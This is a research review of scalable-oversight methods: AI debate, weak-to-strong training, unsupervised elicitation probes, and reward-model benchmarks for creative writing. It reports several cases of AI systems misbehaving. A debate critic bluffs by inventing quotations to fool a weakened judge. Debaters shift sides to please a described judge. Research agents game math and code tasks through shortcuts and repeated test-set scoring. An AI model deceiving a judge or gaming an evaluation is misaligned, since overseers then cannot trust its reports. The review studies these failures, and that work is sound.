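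An answer key also makes it easier to notice that a critic has gone wrong. If most of the math solutions are correct and the critic still wins almost every time, it must be deceiving the judge. But if a critic rejected almost every research proposal, the proposals might be bad. A developer would have to set the word limit without knowing how many rejections to expect.

Rebuttals made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, but they did help in one version of the training experiment. In that version, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. Both sides still used unattractive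 tactics, including capital letters and accusations, and Kenton and colleagues say the debaters did not behave as they had hoped.

They name transfer to tasks without a checkable answer as the most critical open question. On those tasks, they expect a judge to find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering.

### Contested claims that have true answers

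Two studies test debate on questions closer to those people disagree about outside the laboratory. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, for example that pregnant women who catch it have a higher risk of severe illness. Debaters and consultants could cite web pages, including some that contained misinformation. The labels came from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against scientific articles.

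Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views did especially badly with a consultant. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Skeptics improved by seven points with debate and by five with consultancy, and the difference in their final accuracy between the two methods was not statistically significant.

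This comparison is weakened by how the debate judges were chosen. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then picked 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They were only slightly more accurate than the consultancy group before the debates began, so they don't seem to have known much more, but careful readers could still gain more than others from hearing both sides. Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, using only language models as judges. These judges were much less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and debate gave steadier results. The study didn't test whether debate helps people with strong views on the climate.

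*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses technical subjects on which most people have only vague beliefs, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. The judges were not specialists and the researchers had the answers, as in the expert and non-expert designs in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). Each judge first picked one of two statements about a detail of the subject, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

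The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, comes from 92 of the 507 participants in the five experiments with people. Nineteen people corrected a mistake after the debate and four gave up a right answer, a statistically significant difference. The final accuracy is less impressive than the gain, because people guessing at random between two statements would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time. Those who began with a false belief about the general subject went from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but participants' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

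Weaker AI judges gained little. When the models had no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Assigning the models true or false beliefs about each subject also produced mixed results. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, while most of the human participants did not. This explanation fits the hidden-story experiments. If it is right, the human participants also improved because debaters gave them facts.

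The 2026 study also tested whether a debate on one detail would improve people's answers about another detail of the same subject. Accuracy in this group of 89 was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, and Carro and colleagues describe the benefit as carrying over. The evidence for that is weak, since the reported p-value for the final score against guessing, corrected for multiple tests, is 1.0. Even without the correction, guessing would produce a score at least this far from 50% about one time in seven. Carro and colleagues point out that people scored about the same whether the final question concerned the debated detail or a related one. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related detail to 15 points better, so a large loss of benefit would fit the data too.

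Every claim in both studies is either true or false. People disagree about whether the coronavirus vaccines work, but evidence had settled the question before the experiments began. Carro and colleagues deliberately left out subjects with no settled answer, because a debate might change people's minds about them without showing that anyone's judgment had improved. Strong prior beliefs make AI systems harder to oversee, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats them as a challenge in their own right. The experiments show that debate can sometimes correct such beliefs when they are factually wrong, but they don't show how debate affects disagreements about values, where neither side need be mistaken.

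### Questions with no answer key

Much of the same team had earlier tried debate on questions of that kind in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They collected 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. They asked four models for their own answers and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when they reworded it, which left 145. They could not compute a judge's accuracy on these questions, so they used other measures.

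Carro and colleagues first described to each model a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own answer, then asked which side the model would like to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. The paper calls this sycophancy. However, the prompt had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so choosing the easier side was also a sensible way to follow instructions. The judge that decided the debates had no such outlook and was only instructed to be objective, so the study does not show whether switching sides would have helped the models convince the judge described to them.

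The second finding is that when debaters took turns, the judge chose the second speaker's side far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer the first within the same round and had the last word. Having debaters write at the same time removes this advantage. In Kenton and colleagues' basic training setup, the critic always speaks last. The answer key showed that the judge was still reliable, but nobody could check this in the same way on moral questions.

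Debaters also won more often when they defended the answer they had given as their own. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But some of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications to impress a client, have an answer that most people would accept. If the debaters and the judge all favor the honest answer, whoever defends it will tend to win even without arguing better, which could also explain the result. On a given question, about 85% of the judge's verdicts favored the same answer, whoever was arguing. A different model, which compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' own views, rated the arguments they had made against those views as clearer and more relevant.

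A study like this can reveal some faults even if nobody knows the right answer. A judge's verdict on a moral question should not depend on which debater speaks first or how the question is worded, and a researcher can test for both. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a judge could be consistently prejudiced. The 85% figure may mean that one side had the better reasons, or that the judge already favored that side before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a large part. Asking for its verdict before each debate would help to separate these possibilities and show how often debate changes the outcome. If a debate led a judge to advise the siblings to keep their mother at home after all, a researcher could record the change and even trace it to a particular argument, but would need some standard other than accuracy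 to call it an improvement.

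## Training strong models from weak labels or none

Debate and critique are meant to give a judge better grounds for its verdicts. Other methods use poor verdicts or none, and rely on what the strong model has already learned. A model that can write a complicated program has probably learned a good deal about how to tell whether a program does what its user asked. Training then only has to get the model to report what it has learned, which researchers call elicitation.

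Weak-to-strong training uses labels from a less capable supervisor, easy-to-hard generalization uses labels for questions that people can answer reliably, and unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. All three methods need the strong model to have a clear concept of what is being labeled. A model seems more likely to have a clear concept of mathematical correctness than of good advice.

### Labels from a weaker model

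In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran experiments with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and OpenAI's data on which chat replies people prefer. Student models outperformed the weaker models supervising them in almost every setting, but the share of the performance gap they recovered varied greatly by task.

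| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Preferences between chat replies | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the replies first |

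The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the median recovery on language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using each model in a series to label data for the next stronger one helped with chess puzzles but not with preferences. For preferences, training the student on the replies without the preference labels raised recovery by about 10 to 20 points. Recovery reached 30% to 40% only when Burns and colleagues also stopped training at the best moment, which can't be identified without true labels.

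Whether a task is checkable does not by itself predict the result, so the poor recovery on preferences is a less direct warning against extrapolating from checkable tasks than it appears. Chess puzzles have a best move, but recovery on them was still close to zero when the supervisor was very weak. The language datasets also included questions about ethics, which are harder to check.

Nor can random disagreement among the people who labeled the test set explain it. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then appears to have accuracy

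$$e + (1 - 2e)\,a.$$

Label errors shrink the measured accuracies of the weak baseline, the student and the ceiling toward 50% by the same factor. This factor cancels in the recovery, which is one difference in accuracy divided by another. For example, true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% give a recovery of one half. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracies are 56%, 62% and 68%, and the recovery is still one half.

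Burns and colleagues do not establish the cause. They suggest that elicitation works better when the concept is salient, meaning prominent in the model's internal representations, and the benefit of training on the replies is consistent with that. Another possibility is that the ceiling model learns the preferences of particular raters, such as a liking for bulleted lists. Those preferences could be missing from a student even if it represented helpfulness perfectly.

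*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* gives some support to the second explanation, because it shows how much preference datasets differ. Its experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and on the others of the same kind. One remedy, Representation Anchoring, penalizes the student when its internal representations drift far from those it had before training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Yet one student trained this way beat its weak teacher by 0.33 points on its own dataset but scored 2.61 points below the teacher on another helpfulness dataset. A method that works on one open-ended task can therefore fail on another, even when both are described as helpfulness.

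### Labels for easier questions

People can often label easy examples correctly even when they can't do the same for hard ones. If a model trained on easy examples also does well on hard ones, the hard ones don't need labels for training. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data, but other teams reached conflicting results.

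Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that part of the conflict came from letting people decide what counts as difficult. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated difficulty from those results alone, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

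Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the values that best explain which models answered which questions correctly. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training carried over best to neighboring groups and less well as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before.

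This is discouraging for easy-to-hard generalization, but they also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or expert ratings, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models on most of the benchmarks. Questions that people find easy are therefore likely to include many that are hard for models. Human supervisors are limited by what people find difficult, so the questions they can label may cover more of the range of difficulty for models than "easy" implies. If so, the result may be less discouraging, but Kordi and colleagues did not test this directly.

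All six benchmarks have answer keys, so their hard questions have the same kind of answer as their easy ones. A developer might label clear cases of bad advice and hope that the model extends the lesson to the siblings who disagree about the care home. That is a larger step than going from easy to hard benchmark questions. The siblings' case may be hard because two legitimate concerns conflict, and the clear cases would include no examples of that.

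### A probe trained without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known method of unsupervised elicitation, a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. CCS looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that behaves like truth, in that a statement and its negation get opposite values. Few other features of a text follow this rule.

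The method starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. The researcher writes each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$), then runs the model on both versions and records the hidden state for each. The hidden state is a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the network.

The two hidden states differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researcher subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Ideally, most of the remaining difference within a pair reflects which text is true.

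Next comes the probe, a small classifier that turns a normalized hidden state $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)}}.$$

The language model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $\theta$ and $b$, to minimize the average over all pairs of

$$L = \underbrace{\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

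The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is low. A probe that calls everything false would satisfy the confidence term alone, but the consistency term penalizes it.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
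| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

To answer a new question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, and a result above 0.5 should mean "yes". But the last two rows of the table have the same total, so the method cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set. They describe a way to choose between the readings without labels in principle, but the reported scores use the labels for this one choice.

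Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. The researchers also tried to mislead one model by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

CCS can find the wrong feature because truth is not the only one that obeys the negation rule. If the prompt mentions a professor who believes the answer is yes, the professor agrees with exactly one statement in each pair. A probe for the professor's opinion can therefore reach as low a loss as a probe for the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed experimentally that CCS sometimes finds a character's opinion instead of the correct answer.

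On questions of value, the training objective pushes the probe toward a confident answer even when an uncertain one would be more accurate. The right score for "Should they move their mother into a care home?" may be close to 0.5, but a score of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while a confident answer in either direction gives a loss near zero.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger requirement than negation. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a full set of true/false labels that the model finds coherent. It gives a label set $D$ the score

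$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. Labels that track mathematical correctness do well, because once the model has seen enough of them it can guess the rest. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score.

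The researchers tested the method on grade-school math (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and preferences between chat replies (Alpaca). On math, models trained on its labels reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for true labels and 67.0% for CCS. On chat replies, these models agreed with the majority of four raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels. CCS agreed only 53.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, so its moderate success on math did not carry over to preferences.

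Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched a counterpart trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code, the reverse of what the streetlight problem would predict. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better on math and code. However, another reward model graded both assistants, so the higher chat scores may not reflect what users would prefer.

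The same paper also includes a task that is impossible by design. The researchers imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and used the method to pick the better poem in each pair without any information about this preference. As expected, it did no better than guessing. The example shows a limit that matters for values. Unsupervised elicitation can recover a concept the model already has, but it cannot discover which of several reasonable concepts a particular person or community wants the model to use.

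Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested how much of this success depended on the elaborate search. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking a model directly and showing it many correctly labeled examples. On the chat preferences, a single randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of correctly labeled ones. Apparently the examples helped mostly by showing the model what kind of question to answer. Success on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method can extract difficult judgments about quality.

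Shrivastava and colleagues found other reasons for caution. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 improved accuracy by around ten points with true labels, while their own simple unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. They could not reproduce internal coherence maximization on the chat data, where label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also noticed that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA relies on the true labels, because it forces all answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. One obviously false answer can therefore reveal the labels of the others.

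### Test sets without the usual advantages

Those results came from favorable data. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, removed three advantages of standard test sets: nothing in them is more salient than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They compared CCS with several alternatives. Bootstrapped prompting uses the model's own predictions as the labeled examples in its next prompt. A probe based on principal component analysis (PCA) uses the direction in which the paired hidden states vary most. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which answered immediately without written reasoning.

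On GSM8K, adding a line that said a professor had given a certain answer, chosen at random to match the correct or the incorrect solution, lowered most methods' scores by over 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of one solution lowered most of them by less than 2. The size of the drop seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is to the model. The easy-to-hard probe was vulnerable too, even though its training labels were correct.

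The professor is an artificial addition, so the tests on naturally occurring features are more worrying. In LIAR, the dataset of politicians' statements, factual accuracy and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, only combinations of PCA probes tracked accuracy better than leaning. On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but all the methods except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Toxicity is partly a matter of judgment, so the problem is not confined to factual labels.

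The results on imbalance were more mixed. Only CCS and the PCA probe held up on math when every training solution was wrong. This surprised the researchers. If all the claims are false, a text is right exactly when it calls its claim false, so subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth along with the wording. When every training solution was correct, the same two methods became much worse, as expected.

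On computer commands, only the easy-to-hard probe still did well when nearly all the training examples were safe. It scored 0.87 on the larger model, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe had learned only from comparisons of numbers, so this is some of the best evidence that a concept learned on a trivially checkable task can transfer to a very different one. The same probe scored 0.67 on the smaller model. Transfer appears to depend on the model as well as the task, but two models are too few to show a trend.

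When math solutions were mixed with political value claims, some methods ranked the math solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but were about as confident on the value claims. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the purely unsupervised methods learned to separate math from politics instead of true from false. That failure may be a product of the odd mixture, since a real dataset would seldom contain two such different kinds of text. But unwarranted confidence on value claims could easily happen in practice. A developer who asked for the better answer to a contested question would receive the viewpoint most prominent in the model, with a score that made it look like a known fact.

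Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't. They used up to 256 at a time and let each probe vote, reversing any that disagreed with the majority. The second was to add labels from an easy task, either by training one probe on both the CCS objective and these labels, or by giving more weight to probes that did well on that task. Combinations of PCA probes avoided the pull of political leaning on LIAR, but not the pull of toxicity on Civil Comments. No method or combination was reliable across the tests.

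In these tests, the researchers used true labels to decide which direction meant "true", which gave the unsupervised probes an advantage they would not have in practice. But the researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and a newer model that reasons before answering might do better. The results are strong evidence against trusting a method because it works on GSM8K, but weaker evidence against unsupervised elicitation in general.

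### A search that started from preferences

Anthropic's automated study of weak-to-strong training, published in April 2026, started with chat and then moved to math and code, the reverse of most of this work. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and a stronger student, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents looked for training methods that would help the student on chat preferences. The researchers then tried two of these methods on judging math solutions and computer programs.

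Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the performance gap on chat preferences. The agents then worked for another five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.93, built on CCS. It trained a probe without labels, then used the weak teacher's labels to decide which direction meant "better", which CCS can't determine by itself. It also gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed.

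The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set guided the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built its next attempt on it. The trials on math and code are better evidence because those datasets were not used in the search, although the researchers allowed the methods' settings to be retuned. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on math but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

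This is evidence of transfer, but from an open-ended task to checkable ones. Researchers usually hope that a method developed on math will work on advice. Two methods that transferred in the other direction provide little evidence for that, and the results differed sharply even between math and code.

The researchers had to start from preferences because the agents kept finding ways around the problem on math and code. Besides choosing the most common answer and running the programs, the agents worked out which language model had written each program and used that to predict whether the program was correct. The researchers had tried to prevent such tricks, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They had also set aside harder problems to catch methods that worked only on the training data, but methods that exploited patterns in the data passed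 that test too, perhaps because the harder problems had the same patterns.

Math and code are easy to score because their answers can be checked, but this can also make the scores easier to game. Anyone who can run a program can get its label without judging the program, while there is no similar test for which chat reply a rater preferred. The agents could still steal preference labels through the scoring system, but the chat task itself offered them fewer shortcuts. Researchers who choose a checkable task for its clean measurements may therefore be partly measuring how well a method exploits shortcuts.

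The researchers also tested one of the agents' methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using preference data on helpfulness and Anthropic's production training system. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, below the top score, so nobody has reported how the top-scoring method would do on the larger model. The tested method relied on the untrained model having clear preferences between replies, but its preferences on the production data were too faint to correct the weak labels. The researchers suspect that they measured these preferences too crudely, by making the model choose A or B immediately.

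Changing the model and dataset erased the gain, even though the task was still a preference task. Anthropic recommends that agents test their ideas on several domains during the search, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, later had agents optimize several safety benchmarks at once. A broader search would make it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting quirks of one dataset, but it would not show whether the method works on a task where no one can supply the labels for scoring it.

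## Reward models tested on matters of taste

Reward models learn from people's choices between two replies, the kind of data on which weak-to-strong training worked least well. The top reward models reach about 95% accuracy on the best-known benchmark, but in most of its pairs the losing reply contains some kind of mistake. Since 2025, researchers have also tested reward models on pairs of texts in which neither is wrong and readers just like one better.

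### How a reward model learns from choices

A scalar reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a text into one number, the score $r$. The formula given earlier, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, is known as the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair in the training data, developers compute the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

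and adjust the model to reduce it. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen text leads by 2, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen text trails by 2. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change it most. Nothing in the loss depends on why people chose a text. If the rejected texts usually contain mistakes, the model can get most of the way by learning to spot mistakes.

The formula also puts all texts on a single scale. Suppose readers prefer story A to story B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference corresponds to a score lead of about 1, so A must lead C by about 2, which predicts that readers will prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real readers may not fit this prediction if they like A for its jokes and C for its sadness. The model also gives a story the same score for every reader. If readers split 60 to 40, the best possible lead is about 0.4, and even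 a perfectly trained model's ranking doesn't match the preference of 40% of them.

A generative reward model writes a critique of two texts and then picks one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its choice matches the label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a model seldom solves a hard math problem by luck, but a guess between two texts is right half the time. Training therefore also reinforces bad critiques that happen to come before the right choice. When they added a reward for covering the points that human critics had raised, accuracy improved on all seven benchmarks they tried.

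### What the standard benchmarks measure

RewardBench, one of the first benchmarks for reward models, pairs a preferred reply to each prompt with an inferior one. A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the preferred reply higher. *RightDiff* (2026) reports that 2,171 of the benchmark's 2,977 pairs belong to the safety and reasoning groups, which draw on content moderation, math, code and instruction following. The inferior reply in these pairs often has an identifiable fault, such as a wrong calculation or an ignored instruction.

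A model could do very well on pairs like these without any taste. Suppose 90% of the inferior replies contain an error, and a reward model detects every error but guesses on the other pairs. Its accuracy is

$$0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.95.$$

On pairs without errors, the same model would score 50%.

Later benchmarks are harder, but most still test for correctness. In RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the best of four replies, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. RM-Bench tests whether presentation can mislead a reward model. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, a language model rewrites each reply in plainer styles, and the hard pairs set a short correct reply against a longer or more heavily formatted wrong one. Style is only a distraction in this design, but it is a large part of why readers prefer one short story to another.

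The PPE benchmark tests correctness and human preference separately. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), one part has 16,038 preference pairs and the other has 2,555 prompts with verifiable answers. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) also reports subjective and objective tasks separately. Five open reward models in its comparison scored between 75% and 85% on RewardBench's chat pairs, but only between 57% and 64% on PPE's human preferences. Some of that difference may reflect disagreement among the people who made the choices. The two papers also classify some tasks differently. *Beyond Length Scaling* counts PPE's instruction-following items as subjective, while *Diffusion Reward Models* lists them as verifiable.

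### A benchmark with no errors to find

WritingPreferenceBench goes further and is designed to remove every objective difference between the two texts in a pair. ByteDance Seed, an AI research team at TikTok's parent company, and the open-source community M-A-P released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The paper, *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes how they built the 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

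Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from fantasy stories to cover letters, and a language model expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt.

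Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 (fundamentally flawed or off-topic) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favored the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

They then tested seven reward models and 14 LLM judges. The scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the judges 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

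| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

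Ying and colleagues compare the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench's objective tasks. They conclude that training on human preferences mainly teaches models to detect errors, and that judging matters of taste may require written reasoning. The evidence is better for the first conclusion than for the second.

### Checking the headline figures

The case for reasoning is based on one model's score of 81.8% in one language, which the benchmark's project page presents as the result for generative reward models in general. The three reasoning models average 64.6% over both languages, or 58% without the best one. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B does as well as the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model.

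Even that one score may not be reliable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their figures for the Skywork models match the original ones exactly, but their figures for the reasoning models differ in most genres, so they probably copied the Skywork results and ran the reasoning models themselves. They had some reason to welcome a low result, since their own model, Rubric-ARM, scored 63.2%. But the original score is 22 points higher than theirs, and using their score instead reduces the reasoning models' average lead over scalar models in English from about 15 points to about 7.

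The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical to the decimal in seven of eight genres and in the overall average. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the duplication is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows raises the scalar average only to 53.5%. AceMath was designed to grade math, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about reward models trained on general preferences.

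Ying and colleagues stress how unstable the models are across genres, with individual scores ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the percentages fit a total of 11 pairs, although the paper gives a minimum of 20 per category. If there were 11 pairs, these scores correspond to two and nine correct answers. A model that guessed would score at least that far from 50% about one time in fifteen, so at least one such result is likely among 21 models. Some of the variation looks like more than noise, however, because 13 of the 14 LLM judges scored below 50% on English scripts. The judges may share a taste that differs from the annotators', though there seem to be only 23 scripts.

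The matching for length is also imperfect. The chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that simply picked the longer text might therefore score above chance, which makes the low scores more surprising and the high ones harder to interpret.

The 95% comes from published results on RewardBench. *Beyond Correctness* does not report RewardBench scores for the models it tests. Xu and colleagues give results on both benchmarks for several models, which allows a fairer comparison.

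| Model | RewardBench, chat | RewardBench, hard chat | WritingPreferenceBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 70.0% | 59.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 85.3% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Rubric-RM | 88.2% | 74.1% | 60.3% |
| Rubric-ARM | 89.4% | 79.6% | 63.2% |

These models lose 23 to 28 points compared with ordinary chat and 10 to 16 compared with hard chat, so the drop is real but smaller than the headline 42 points. The contrast is starker for the Skywork-Llama model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that it led the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out, even after its makers had removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts. On WritingPreferenceBench, its accuracy was close to chance in both languages.

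Judging how bad a score of 60% is requires knowing how often people agree on these pairs. Ying and colleagues measured agreement while training the annotators but do not report it, and they give no score for human judges. Their acceptance rule doesn't ensure strong agreement either. If none of the three annotators scores the two texts equally, at least two will always favor the same text, so a pair that divided them two to one could still qualify. The average gap of 1.3 points between chosen and rejected English texts suggests that many pairs were clearer than that. Rubric-ARM's 63.2% would be respectable if new readers agreed with the labels 70% of the time, but poor if they agreed 95% of the time.

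### Newer judges on the same pairs

Newer models also score low. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 on a sample of 263 WritingPreferenceBench pairs, and they scored between 51% and 64%. The same judges averaged 82% when they had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning reached the correct answer and had a reference answer to compare it with.

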